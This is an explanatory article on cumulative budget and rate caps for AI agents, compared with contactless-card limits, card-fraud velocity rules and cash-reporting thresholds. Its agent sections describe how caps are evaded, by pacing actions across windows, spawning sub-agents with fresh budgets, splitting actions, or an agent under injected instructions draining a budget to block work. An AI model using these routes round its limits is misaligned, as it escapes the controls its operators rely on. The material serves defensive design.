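# Budget and rate caps against harm that builds up from many harmless-looking agent actions

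## How permitted actions add up, and what a cap can bound

A budget cap limits how much a person, program or organisation may do in total, and a rate cap limits how much they may do in a given time. Banks cap what a card can spend in a day, trading firms cap the position a desk may hold, and web services cap the requests one user may send in a minute. Developers now put similar limits on AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions such as purchases, file changes and messages. Caps guard against harm that builds up from many small actions that are each within the rules, such as purchases that add up to a ruinous bill or data transfers that together let someone steal a model.

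### Why a check on single actions misses the total

Suppose an office gives an agent a payment card, and the only rule is that orders above $50 need a manager's approval. The stock sensor in the supply cupboard breaks and reports every ten minutes that the printer has run out of toner. Each time, the agent orders a $40 cartridge. After a day, it has spent $5,760 on 144 orders, all of which complied with the rule.

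The $50 rule is a per-action check, a control that evaluates one action at a time and keeps no running total. Its only input is the order, and the 144th order has the same price, seller and purpose as the first. Any check that uses only the order must give the same result for both. Lowering the limit can't separate the order the office needed from the rest, because a $45 limit still allows them all and a $39 limit blocks them all.

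People who approve actions one at a time have the same difficulty. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. In their main example, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Two thirds of the study's unsafe requests were like this one, unsafe only because of earlier steps. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the next action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's instruction and a log of everything the agent had done still approved 39 of 120, about a third.

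A cap would not have caught the invoice file, however, because it was only one file sent to one recipient. The violation was in where the data came from. Caps suit cases like the toner orders, where the damage builds up as the same action is repeated.

### What a cap consists of

A cumulative cap limits the total of some quantity, such as dollars, bytes or actions, over a period, called the window, or over a whole task. Each action has a charge, which is the amount it adds to the total. The principal is the agent, workflow, account, card or organisation that the total belongs to. The budget is how much the principal may still use before the cap stops it. With a cap of $200 a day, the office agent could have bought five cartridges before the sixth order failed. A rate cap limits how much may happen per unit of time.

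*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for agents that manage computer clusters, gives each agent and session separate budgets for tool calls, changes per time window, model tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and spending. These budgets target runaway loops, which the paper describes as the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker.

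A hard cap stops further action at the limit, while a soft cap only sends a warning. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a product that does both. It sends emails when spending passes 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and above 100% it pauses the service until the next budget period unless someone lifts the cap. With warnings alone, the loss depends on how soon somebody reads them. If an agent spending $2 a minute triggers a warning at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent will have spent another $7,560.

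Some designs pause the agent at the limit until a person authorises it to continue. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for military agents, scores every action from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible) and requires the agent to stop for fresh authorisation once the running total reaches the commander's budget. How strictly such a cap limits the agent depends on how readily the person approves its requests. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

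### Windows and token buckets

Every cap that lasts longer than one task needs a rule for when old actions stop counting. The simplest is the fixed window, a counter that returns to zero at set times such as midnight. Its weakness is that an agent can use the full cap just before a reset and again just after. antirez's *Rate Limiting Patterns*, a guide for programmers, gives the example of a user limited to 100 requests a minute who sends 100 at 12:00:59 and 100 more at 12:01:01. Both batches comply, though 200 requests arrive in two seconds. In general, a fixed window with cap C allows up to 2C in a period that includes one reset, however short the period is. For spending caps, the maximum is usually a little under 2C because the last purchase before the reset rarely brings the total to exactly C.

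A sliding window closes the reset gap. The system stores the time of every action, discards entries older than the window, and counts the rest, so no period of that length can contain more than C actions. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) puts the memory needed at 8 bytes per stored request, compared with 16 bytes per user for a fixed window. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, that means 800 megabytes instead of 16. A company with a few thousand agents would hardly notice the difference, so memory is a poor reason for it to accept the gap.

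A token bucket, whose tokens are permits rather than units of text, holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. An action with charge s may go ahead only if the bucket contains at least s tokens, which the action then removes. Over any period of length T, a principal can use at most b + rT tokens, because the bucket starts with at most b and gains at most rT.

Network engineers have long used this bound for data traffic. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, Partridge and Guerin, 1997) adds a peak rate p, which limits how fast a full bucket can drain. If M is the size of the largest packet, the data sent in time T may not exceed M + min[pT, rT + b − M]. Without a peak rate, this reduces to rT + b. Over a long period the peak rate makes no difference to the total, but it spreads out a burst, which gives someone more time to notice a burst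 of agent actions.

The table compares the worst cases for the three caps when each has a nominal limit of 100 actions a day. The token bucket holds 100 tokens and refills at 100 a day.

| Cap | Most in a few seconds | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 30 days | Memory per principal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed window | 200 | 200 | 3,100 | 16 bytes |
| Sliding window | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 800 bytes |
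| Token bucket | 100 | 200 | 3,100 | 16 bytes |

A full bucket allows 200 actions in a day, as the fixed window does, but the agent can take the second hundred only as fast as the bucket refills. An operator who wants a maximum of 100 actions in any 24 hours has to choose the bucket size b and the refill rate r so that b plus a day's refill equals 100, for instance 20 tokens and 80 a day. The largest burst is then 20 actions, which may be too few for a busy morning.

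### From a limit on actions to a limit on harm

All these caps limit a quantity, and how much harm follows depends on what one unit of that quantity can do. Parkinson and colleagues, who meter an agent's access rights with a token bucket, write of their own guarantee that "the bound limits exposure rather than harm". A rough bound on harm comes from multiplying four terms:

harm ≤ h × C × W × P

Here h is the most harm one unit of charge can do, C is the cap per window, W is the number of windows the period touches, and P is the number of principals with their own cap. If five agents may each spend $200 a day, and every dollar could be wasted, the worst loss over 30 calendar days is 1 × 200 × 30 × 5 = $30,000. An operator who sets the cap at $200 a day may not realize that the total could be this large.

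Attackers get round a cap by enlarging one of these terms. They can enlarge W by waiting. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated purchasing agents and found that a budget that reset in each of three windows let through 72% of a campaign that the attacker had paced. An attacker can also gain an extra window by timing a burst of actions around a reset.

P grows when an attacker opens more accounts, or when an agent starts sub-agents that each get a fresh budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a delegation scheme in which limits can only shrink as authority passes from the user to an agent and on to its sub-agents, and software outside the agents keeps the tally. Sharing that tally matters as much as shrinking the limits, because ten sub-agents that each had nine tenths of the parent's limit, counted separately, could together use nine times that limit. If they all draw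 on one budget, as Parkinson and colleagues require, the parent's cap replaces C × P, and adding sub-agents does not increase the total they can use.

h grows when the charge is too low for what the action does. Mohammadi points out that a cap that counts actions treats a cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract alike, so an agent under such a cap does the most damage by making every action large. Charging by value removes that incentive but creates an incentive to pass off a final payment as refundable. C grows whenever someone persuades the owner to raise the cap or grant a top-up.

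Splitting means dividing one large act into parts, or among several principals, so that each stays under a limit. It works well against a per-action check. For example, 125 orders of $40 get a $5,000 purchase past the office's $50 rule. A cumulative dollar cap adds the parts together, provided the system does not ignore small charges. Splitting among principals still works against such a cap, because it raises P. A shared trigger is one event or instruction that makes many agents act the same way at once. It makes the worst case likely, even if it enlarges no term, because a whole fleet of agents can then overspend together.

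Missed harm is harm that happens even though the total never reaches the cap. It is unavoidable where a single unit can do unacceptable damage, because any cap above zero permits one unit. For example, an agent can disclose private data in seconds. Where misuse of an authority can't be undone, Parkinson and colleagues recommend prohibiting that authority outright or requiring approval for each use.

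### Reserving before acting

The formula also assumes that the total stays at or below C, which depends on when the system updates the count. The easy method is to compare the recorded total with the cap, let the action run, and add its charge afterwards. If actions run one at a time, the total can pass the cap by less than one charge. The pause rule in *The Controllability Trap* allows the same overshoot, because it takes effect once the total has reached the budget.

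Parallel actions make the overshoot much larger. Suppose the cap is $100, the recorded total is $99.99, and an agent starts 200 model calls at once, each costing up to $0.50. The software compares that total with the cap once for each call, finds it below the cap every time, and allows all 200. If each call costs the full $0.50, the final bill is $199.99, almost $100 over the cap.

Slow reporting has the same effect. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* warns that spend caps take effect after a delay of about ten minutes and that users pay for the excess. At $30 a minute, the excess could reach about $300. Google Cloud advises customers to set the budget slightly below their absolute limit, which works when the overshoot is small. In the example with 200 calls, the safety margin would have to be the entire $100. If the operator allows only ten calls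 at a time, the margin falls to $5 and a cap of $95 is enough.

Even a short delay in observing losses can make a circuit breaker ineffective against a fast burst. Mohammadi simulated one that halted all agents once the observed loss reached the limit. The final loss was 1.03 times the limit with instant observation and 2.2 times the limit when observation lagged by fifty time steps, the length of the burst.

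Reserving budget before each action avoids the overshoot. The system first estimates the most the action could cost. It adds this estimate to the amount already spent and the amounts on hold for actions in progress. If the sum exceeds the cap, the system refuses the action. Otherwise it places a hold for the estimated amount and lets the action start. When the action ends, the actual cost replaces the hold, and any unused amount returns to the budget. With $99.99 already spent, all 200 calls in the example would fail this test.

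The comparison and the hold must happen as one indivisible step, or parallel actions can still pass on the same balance. Khan (2026) demonstrated this in *Token Budgets* with three simultaneous model calls, each costing 23 units, under a cap of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Without a lock on the shared balance, all three calls went ahead and spent 69 units in all 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, none of the 30 trials exceeded the cap. The settings made these outcomes almost certain, so the trials show how overspending can happen but don't measure how often it happens in practice.

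When several caps apply, the same step has to cover all of them. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each amount in the daily, weekly and monthly budgets together. Mohammadi's system reserves it together in the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the organisation that owns it. If an action would push any one of those balances over its budget, the system refuses the action and places no hold on the others.

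Reservations tie up more money than the calls end up spending. In Khan's locked version, each call reserved 31 units, so only one of the three could start, although two would have fitted at their actual cost. Khan's default estimator reserves four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input lowers this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. Reservation also needs a dependable upper estimate, which is not possible for some models because providers bill for hidden reasoning text that the caller's output limit does not restrict.

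A budget can also be overspent when several machines keep copies of its balance, because each machine may approve spending that the others have not yet recorded. Guan accepts some inconsistency between machines so that the limiter keeps working when the network fails. That is reasonable for ordinary web traffic, where a few extra requests do little harm. For irreversible actions, Mohammadi insists on coordination, arguing that a budget which agents can spend twice "provides telemetry rather than control".

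### Where to set the cap

A lower cap prevents more harm but also stops more legitimate actions. Each legitimate action it stops is a false block, and the resulting losses include the delay, the lost task and the time someone spends sorting it out. It makes sense to keep lowering the cap until the next small reduction would cause as much loss through false blocks as it would prevent in harm.

In an illustrative case, 10 of 10,000 agent runs are harmful, and the operator considers cutting the cap from 200 actions per run to 100. The cut would block about 200 more good runs at a cost of $20 each, or $4,000 in total. To break even, it would have to avert an average of $400 of harm per harmful run. This threshold rises sharply as harmful runs become rarer. If only one of the 10,000 runs were harmful, the cut would have to avert $4,000 of harm in that run.

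Lowering a cap can be worthwhile overall even if part of the reduction costs more than the harm it averts. Suppose that only 40 of the 200 blocked runs needed more than 150 actions, and that harm accrues evenly with each action. Lowering the cap from 200 to 150 actions then costs $800 and, in the $500 case, averts $2,500 of harm. Lowering it further to 100 costs another $3,200 but averts only another $2,500. The operator should set the cap at around 150, although someone comparing only 200 and 100 would choose 100.

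This arithmetic holds only if harmful runs are accidents, such as those caused by a broken sensor, and their pattern stays the same after the cap is lowered. An adversary who learns of the new cap can split each harmful run of 200 actions into two runs of 100. The lower cap then prevents no harm, but the operator still pays $4,000 for the false blocks. It still has some value if extra runs cost the attacker money or give the defender more chances to notice. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent controlled by injected instructions can also deliberately use up the budget to block legitimate work, and a tighter cap makes that attack easier.

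## Contactless card payments: a cumulative cap written into law

A contactless card lets its holder pay by tapping it on a shop's terminal, without entering a PIN. Anyone who finds or steals the card can do the same. A limit on each payment does little to stop them, because they can split their spending into smaller payments. EU law therefore adds a cumulative cap, as UK law did until March 2026. Once contactless payments reach a set total value or number, the next payment requires the PIN, which a thief usually doesn't know.

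The cap is a condition of an exemption from "strong customer authentication", which EU and UK payment law normally requires. This means two independent proofs drawn from something the customer knows (such as a PIN), something they hold (such as a card) and something about their body (such as a fingerprint). A tap proves only that someone holds the card. Article 11 of the EU's technical standards, *Contactless payments at point of sale*, lets the issuer, the bank or payment firm behind the card, accept a tap alone for payments of up to €50, provided that contactless payments since the customer last authenticated either total no more than €150 or number no more than five. The UK kept this structure after it left the EU. Its limits from 2021 were £100 a payment, £300 in total and five payments, according to *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025), a discussion paper by the UK regulator, the Financial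 Conduct Authority (FCA).

At the cap, the owner enters a four-digit PIN and continues, while a thief without the PIN has to stop. A false block therefore delays the owner by a few seconds, which makes a low cap tolerable. It can be more disruptive if the system handles it badly. One bank told the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, that its cards declined the tap at a certain point, with a standard message that didn't mention the PIN.

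### The amount limit and the count limit

Issuers were unsure how to read the word "or" in Article 11, and one asked the EBA whether it could choose between the €150 limit and the five-payment limit. The EBA answered in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that an issuer applies one or the other, "but not both". The issuer may decide payment by payment, though the EBA suggests choosing one limit at the outset.

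Under the count limit, five payments of €50 pass, for a total of €250, but a sixth payment needs a PIN even if all six were for €1. Under the amount limit, 150 payments of €1 pass, but a fourth payment of €50 needs a PIN. The article's own wording is slightly looser. It counts only "previous" payments towards the €150, so read literally, it would let someone who had already spent exactly €150 tap for another €50. The EBA's answer removes that overshoot by treating €150 as a limit on the sum of all the payments.

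The table shows how each choice affects a thief who wants to spend as much as possible and an owner who spends 18 pounds or euros each time. The average UK contactless payment is just under £18, according to UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade body. The last two rows use higher limits that the FCA discussed in 2025, and the first of those rows keeps the count at five.

| Single, amount and count limits | Thief's maximum, amount limit | Thief's maximum, count limit | Owner's taps before a PIN, amount limit | Owner's taps before a PIN, count limit |
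| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €50, €150, five | €150 | €250 | 8 | 5 |
| £100, £300, five | £300 | £500 | 16 | 5 |
| £150, £450, five | £450 | £750 | 25 | 5 |
| £200, £2,000, ten | £2,000 | £2,000 | 111 | 10 |

With the UK's limits of £100 per payment and either £300 or five payments between PIN checks, the amount limit was better for both the owner and the issuer. It cut the most a thief could spend by £200, and a typical owner had to enter a PIN about a third as often. The count limit treats a £2 coffee and a £100 pair of shoes the same, so it interrupts owners who make many small purchases and lets a thief spend more by making large ones. A count is simpler, though, because it needs no conversion when the owner pays in several currencies.

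The EBA lets issuers ask for a PIN before either limit is reached when a payment looks suspicious under their own fraud rules.

### What resets the counter

The window has no fixed length, since it runs from one authentication to the next, which may be a day or a year later. In a separate answer, also titled *Contactless payments at point of sale*, the EBA explains that only authentication in person, at a shop terminal or a cash machine, resets the counter, so authenticating an online purchase doesn't.

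The EBA gives no reason for the restriction, but it matters when the owner hasn't noticed that the card is missing. If online purchases reset the counter, each authenticated order the owner placed would let the thief spend another £300. According to Revolut's help page *What's my contactless limit?*, customers of the payment app can reset the counter in the app as well as by chip and PIN. An app reset is safe as long as the customer knows where the card is.

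A thief can make contactless payments only up to what remains of the card's cumulative limit. That is the full £300 if the card is stolen just after a PIN entry, but only £20 if the counter already stands at £280. If thefts were spread evenly across the counter's range, the average amount available would be about £150. The cap limits losses in this way only if the thief cannot reset the counter. For the same reason, a spending cap on an AI agent gives little protection if the agent can reach the credential that renews its budget.

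### Card, device or account

Many people have several ways to pay from one account, such as a plastic card, a copy of it on a phone and a second card for a spouse. The EBA's *Application of the low-value contactless exemption* requires a separate counter for each payment instrument, so the plastic card and its digital copy count as two principals. A thief who takes a wallet with three cards could spend up to £900 under the UK's amount limit. A stolen phone adds less to the possible loss, because services such as Apple Pay check the user's face, fingerprint or passcode.

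The firm that put the question to the EBA argued that a shared counter would be worse. It would reduce the number of budgets, but if a PIN entry on any device reset the counter for the whole account, an owner who lost one device and kept using the others would keep renewing the thief's budget.

An issuer could avoid both problems by adding up spending across the account and letting each PIN entry clear only the payments made with that device. According to the same submission, this would be hard because the industry had no common system to track totals across devices, currencies, and online and offline payments, and building one would mean replacing most cards and terminals.

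The issuer doesn't see offline payments as they happen, so the card's chip has to count them. In its old guidance, reprinted in *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025), the FCA allowed issuers to count either in the chip or on their own computers, and told them to consider the risk that payments over the limit might get through.

Fares and parking fees paid at unattended terminals do not count towards the cap. They have a separate exemption, partly because a ticket gate has nowhere to enter a PIN. A thief can therefore keep travelling on a stolen card after shops have started asking for the PIN, unless the issuer blocks the card.

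### How the UK limit rose, and what happened to fraud

The UK's first contactless cards, in 2007, were limited to £10 a payment. The consumer organisation Which? lists later increases to £15 in 2010, £30 in 2015, £45 in 2020 and £100 in 2021. The industry chose the £30 limit itself, well below the legal maximum of €50, then about £45. It moved up to that maximum in 2020, and the increase to £100 required a change in the rules.

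Contactless fraud came to £41.5 million in 2023, according to UK Finance figures that the FCA cites. That was 19% more than in 2022, but only about 6% of all unauthorised fraud (payments the account holder did not approve). UK Finance noted that contactless spending had grown much faster than the fraud. UK Finance (2025) reported that the losses then fell by 1% in 2024, the first drop since 2020.

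It is hard to tell how much the £100 limit contributed. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses on all lost and stolen cards, including thefts from cash machines, at £77.2 million in 2021 and £100.2 million in 2022, the first full year with the higher limit. But losses were already £94.8 million in 2019, before the pandemic kept people out of shops, so most of the 30% rise may have been a return to normal.

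By 2025 the FCA was citing a contactless fraud rate of about 1.3p for every £100 spent, against 6p for all unauthorised fraud. This comparison is weak evidence that the cap works. About 70% of card fraud losses in 2024 came from remote purchases, where criminals need only the card's details and can work from anywhere. Contactless fraud would probably have the lower rate even with a looser cap, because a criminal has to get hold of the card and take it into a shop.

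### The regulator's worst case

The FCA's *Quarterly Consultation* (CP25/24, 2025) proposed to abolish the limits. It estimated that if issuers raised the single limit to £150 and the cumulative limit to £450, fraud could increase by up to £31.3 million a year over three years. The FCA describes this as a rise of 131% on the current contactless fraud rate. But £31.3 million is only about 75% of the £41.5 million lost in 2023, so the 131% must use a different base.

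The estimate assumes that every firm raises its limits and that firms and fraudsters react as they did in 2021. The FCA considers this highly unlikely. Issuers must refund unauthorised payments, which gives them a reason to keep fraud low. More people also now pay by phone. The share of UK adults registered for a mobile payment service rose from 42% in 2023 to 57% in 2024. If the fraud figures after 2021 also reflect the reopening of shops, the estimate is too high for that reason too.

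In another respect the estimate isn't a worst case, because the reform lets firms set limits well above £150 and £450. The FCA's earlier paper had floated a limit of £200 per payment and a cumulative limit of £2,000, nearly seven times the old cumulative limit. CP25/24 gives no fraud estimate for limits that high or for removing them.

The FCA also did not put a value on the time that higher limits would save, which is needed to weigh harm against false blocks. UK Finance's total of £311 billion in contactless card payments in 2025 allows a rough estimate. One PIN entry for every £300 spent makes about 1.04 billion entries a year, and one for every £450 makes about 690 million. Raising the cumulative limit from £300 to £450 would then avoid about 350 million entries, so the worst case of £31.3 million in extra fraud works out at about 9p per avoided entry. At £15 an hour, 9p is the value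 of roughly 20 seconds of someone's time. The true cost per avoided entry would be higher if many people already reset their counters at cash machines, and lower if fraud rose by less than the worst case.

The higher single limit would add little to these savings. According to the consultation, 82% of contactless payments are below £25 and more than 90% are below £50, so few purchases come near £100. For most customers, PIN requests come from the cumulative cap.

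### Why the UK let issuers decide

The reform began when the Prime Minister wrote to regulators, asking them to do more for economic growth. The FCA offered to reconsider the contactless limits, among about 50 other measures. It argued that fixed limits fall behind prices, that fraud detection has improved and that issuers, who pay for most of the fraud, are well placed to judge the risk. The £100 limit also looked arbitrary because phone payments have no such limit.

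From 19 March 2026, the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) replaced all three limits with a single condition, that the issuer has identified the payment "as posing a low level of risk". The issuer must also monitor transactions for fraud.

Issuers can still use limits to decide what counts as low risk, and the new guidance recommends them as clear and easy for customers to understand. It also drops the words "but not both", so an issuer can now combine the amount limit with the count limit, restricting a thief to five payments and £300 in total. Customers making only small purchases would then have to enter a PIN on every sixth one.

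Most of the public didn't want the change. When the FCA first asked for views, 78% of the consumers who responded wanted to keep the £100 limit, and 56% of industry respondents preferred no change. People who write to a regulator may not be typical, but in a representative survey by Opinium for UK Finance, 76% favoured a limit of £100 or lower. In the later consultation, 84% of public respondents opposed the proposal. Consumer groups warned of more fraud and asked for safeguards for vulnerable customers. Consumer Scotland welcomed the planned guidance and the FCA's promise to monitor fraud.

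Industry respondents to the later consultation were more favourable, though several wanted to keep a common single limit so that customers and shops wouldn't face a different one for each bank. In the first round, a few firms had gone further and called for ending the cumulative limits, arguing that analysing each transaction for signs of fraud works better. Others had suggested a cumulative limit of £450 to £600, or eight to ten payments.

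The FCA acknowledged that it was going against majority opinion, but replied that most objectors assumed issuers would raise their limits, which the issuers had said they didn't plan to do soon. It delayed the start by three months, strengthened the guidance on vulnerable customers and told issuers to consider letting people set their own limits. Personal limits are unlikely to do much for most customers. Industry feedback suggests that fewer than 1% of those who can change their limit do so, so the issuer's default determines the risk for nearly everyone else.

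### What issuers have done since

Little has changed so far. Shortly before the reform took effect, all 13 card providers that Which? asked, including Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Monzo and NatWest, said they had no immediate plans to raise or remove the £100 limit. Several months later, FICO, which sells fraud-detection software, still described £100 as the current limit in its article *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics*.

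An issuer would have trouble raising the single-payment limit alone, because many shop terminals decline any contactless card payment above £100. UK Finance points out that the terminals and the industry rules behind them would have to change too. An issuer could loosen the cumulative limit without those changes, because the issuer or the card's chip keeps the count. Firms also told the FCA that they would welcome more flexibility on the cumulative and count limits, though they had little interest in raising the single limit. If UK limits loosen, the cumulative cap may therefore be loosened first, and customers would notice only being asked for a PIN less often.

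The EU limits were still €50, €150 and five payments in March 2025, when the FCA compared rules in different countries. The EU was then preparing a new payment services regulation to replace the law behind these limits, and had not yet decided how to treat contactless payments.

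## Card-fraud velocity rules and cash-reporting thresholds

The contactless counter doesn't stop a thief who has copied a card's number and shops online. Banks, merchants and payment processors look for that kind of theft with velocity rules, which limit how often something may happen, or how much money may move, in a given period. They usually keep these limits secret. In contrast, the US publishes the daily cash total above which a bank must report a customer to the government, and some people split their deposits to stay below it.

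### The parts of a velocity rule

A velocity rule has a key, a measure, a window, a threshold and a response. The key is what the total is kept for, such as a card, a device, a delivery address or a merchant. The measure is either the number of payments or their combined value. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (Fariha, Khan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "more than five transactions in one minute". If the key is the card, the software counts the card's payments over the last 60 seconds each time a new one arrives, including the new one, and triggers the response if there are more than five.

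The response may be to decline the payment, send it to an analyst, or ask the customer for further proof of identity. Asking for proof inconveniences an honest customer least, much like a PIN request at a shop terminal. In the terms used for agent budgets, the key corresponds to the principal and the threshold to a cumulative cap over a short window. The difference is that one payment can count towards many totals at once, because it involves a card, a device and a merchant.

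Fraud teams need several keys and windows because thieves work at different speeds. Suppose one thief buys 1,000 stolen card numbers and wants to know which still work. The thief tries each with a €1 purchase at one online shop, from one device, at 20 a minute. Another thief spends €60 three times a day with a single stolen number, hoping the owner doesn't read the statement. The table shows how four illustrative rules would handle both thieves.

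| Key and measure | Window | Threshold | 1,000 card tests | Slow spending on one card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payments per card | 1 minute | 5 | Never reached | Never reached |
| Payments per device | 1 minute | 5 | Stops the 6th test | Never reached |
| Spending per card | 1 day | €300 | Never reached | Never reached |
| Spending per card | 7 days | €1,000 | Never reached | Stops the 17th payment, after €960 |

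Rules that track each card separately can't detect the card tests, because each card makes only one payment. If refused attempts don't count toward the limit, the device rule only slows the thief. At five tests a minute, 1,000 tests take 200 minutes instead of 50. Some systems therefore use blacklists. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes rules that blacklist a user, email address or card after one suspicious event, so that the software declines whatever comes from it later.

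A thief can respond by switching devices. The shop could then count all payments under €2 that it receives in an hour, whoever makes them, but with the same rule, a charity that takes small donations would block its donors whenever an appeal went well. Limits per network address have a similar problem, because everyone in an office or university may share one address. Counting across a wider group makes it harder for a thief to split the activity, but it also makes more strangers share a budget.

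False blocks also add up across rules. If ten rules each stop 0.5% of legitimate payments, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 4.9%. Real rules overlap, so the total is usually lower, but a team that judges each rule alone won't see the total.

### Choosing the threshold

To set a threshold, a bank can replay past payments whose outcomes it knows and see which ones each setting would have stopped. The two main measures are recall, the share of all fraud that the system catches, and precision, the share of stopped payments that were fraud. A lower threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision.

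Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017), in *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, tested whether a card's history could reduce false blocks. The researchers, from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, used about 900 million of the bank's card transactions from roughly three years. Their software automatically generated measures such as the card's average payment, the average time between payments and the number of countries where the card had been used. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then estimated the probability that each new payment was fraudulent.

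They trained the model on 2.663 million transactions, chose the threshold on another 326,000 and tested it on 1.852 million. Among the thresholds that caught at least 89% of fraud, they picked the one with the highest precision, which is the share of stopped payments that were fraudulent. They compared the result with BBVA's risk scores and with a model that used only the details of the current payment. Precision rose from 0.1166 with BBVA's scores to 0.41 with card history.

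That version would nevertheless have cost the bank more money, as the study's estimates show.

| System | Precision | False blocks | Cost of false blocks | Missed frauds | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBVA's scores | 0.1166 | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| Current payment only | 0.187 | 162,302 | €96,139 | 5,061 | €818,990 | €915,129 |
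| Card history | 0.41 | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| Card history, weighted by amount | about 0.22 | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

BBVA's scores and the card-history model missed similar numbers of frauds, but the ones the card-history model missed were much larger, at about €122 each compared with €26. The researchers fixed this by multiplying each payment's fraud probability by its amount before applying the threshold, so a €1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud ranks the same as a €100 payment with a 50% chance. The new version saved about €190,000 compared with BBVA's scores, but had about half the precision of the first version. A bank choosing by precision would have picked the wrong system, at least at these prices.

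The researchers set the cost of a missed fraud at the whole payment. For a false block, they assumed that half of the customers would get the payment through on another try and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee from the merchant's bank on the rest. Wrongly blocking a €100 payment therefore cost the bank an average of 87.5 cents. This estimate leaves out the shop's lost sale, the customer's embarrassment and the chance that the customer switches to another bank's card.

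Small increases in the assumed cost of a false block reverse the ranking. An increase of €1 would put the high-precision model ahead of BBVA's scores, and an increase of about €5.30 would also put it ahead of the version weighted by amount. A call to customer service could plausibly cost the bank €5, so the best threshold depends on a cost that the bank had not yet measured. The researchers left the effect on customer retention to future work.

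The test also used only cards with at least one fraud, so fraud was much more common than in ordinary traffic. The high-precision model stopped about 3% of legitimate payments. If it did the same across all 900 million transactions, where roughly one in 8,000 was a known fraud, fewer than one in 200 stopped payments would be fraudulent. Spending on cards without fraud may be steadier and set off fewer false alarms, but the precision of 0.41 doesn't simply carry over to all of a bank's card payments.

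In the study, updating the card histories only every 35 days instead of streaming the data lowered precision from 0.41 to 0.36, a smaller drop than one might expect. Old averages describe a customer's normal shopping well enough, but they can't reveal six payments in the last minute. A bank that saves money by updating less often therefore still needs live counters to detect bursts.

### What false declines cost everyone else

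Wedge and colleagues also cite a 2015 report by Javelin Strategy & Research, a consultancy, which put wrongly blocked sales at $118 billion and actual card fraud at $9 billion. About one in six customers had a valid payment declined in the past year. After a decline, 26% of shoppers bought less from that merchant and 32% stopped buying there.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a stolen $100 is a loss of $100 to somebody, while a blocked $100 sale costs the shop only its profit margin, or nothing if the customer pays with another card. But shops' lost sales don't appear in a bank's accounts, which gives the bank a reason to set its thresholds lower than shops would want.

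These figures are more than a decade old, but in 2025 Fariha and colleagues repeated the general complaint that rule-based systems produce too many false positives, citing work published between 2002 and 2023. They aim for a false-positive rate below 5%. A system that just met that target would raise almost 50,000 false alarms per million legitimate payments.

Part of the difficulty is that a declined payment usually leaves no evidence of whether it was honest, whereas cardholders report the frauds that a bank lets through. At one of the two online merchants that Aparício and colleagues studied, the system automatically declined about 14 times as many payments as investigators confirmed to be fraud. The researchers left those declines out of training, because a model trained on its own declines treats them as correct. A merchant could get an unbiased estimate of how many declined payments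 are honest by letting through a small random sample of them, though it would have to accept some fraud.

### Old rules and full review queues

Fraudsters change their methods, so a rule that worked when an analyst wrote it may later catch only honest customers. But deleting a rule can change how other rules behave. For example, one rule might accept payments from long-standing customers and take priority over another that declines the sixth payment in an hour. If the first rule is removed, the second starts blocking those customers. Similarly, removing a rule that adds cards to a blacklist disables any rule that relies on the list.

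Aparício and colleagues therefore tested whole sets of rules instead of single ones. Their software switched rules on and off, replayed the merchant's past payments and kept the combinations that performed best. At one merchant it removed about half of 193 rules while keeping at least 95% of the original recall. At the other it removed about 80% without raising the false-positive rate. The data covered only six months, and a rule against a rare kind of attack might look useless over that period but still be worth keeping, so the results are a better guide to which rules to review than to which ones to delete.

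Analysts' time is another limit. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, report that banks with fixed thresholds regularly generate more alerts than their staff can handle. In busy periods, the alerts they drop can exceed 30% of capacity. In the study's simulation, once analysts reached their daily capacity, all remaining payments that day were treated as legitimate. A thief who caused enough false alerts in the morning could then make fraudulent payments in the afternoon without review. Shen and Kurshan propose choosing a new threshold every hour based on the remaining review capacity. In tests on 724,000 card transactions from 2016, this reduced fraud losses compared with fixed thresholds.

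### A threshold that everyone knows

A thief can discover a secret threshold by trial and error, though some cards will be blocked in the process, but the US cash-reporting threshold is public. Banks, casinos and money services businesses, such as money-transfer shops, must file a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, where investigators can search it. The threshold is a soft cap because the customer may still deposit the money.

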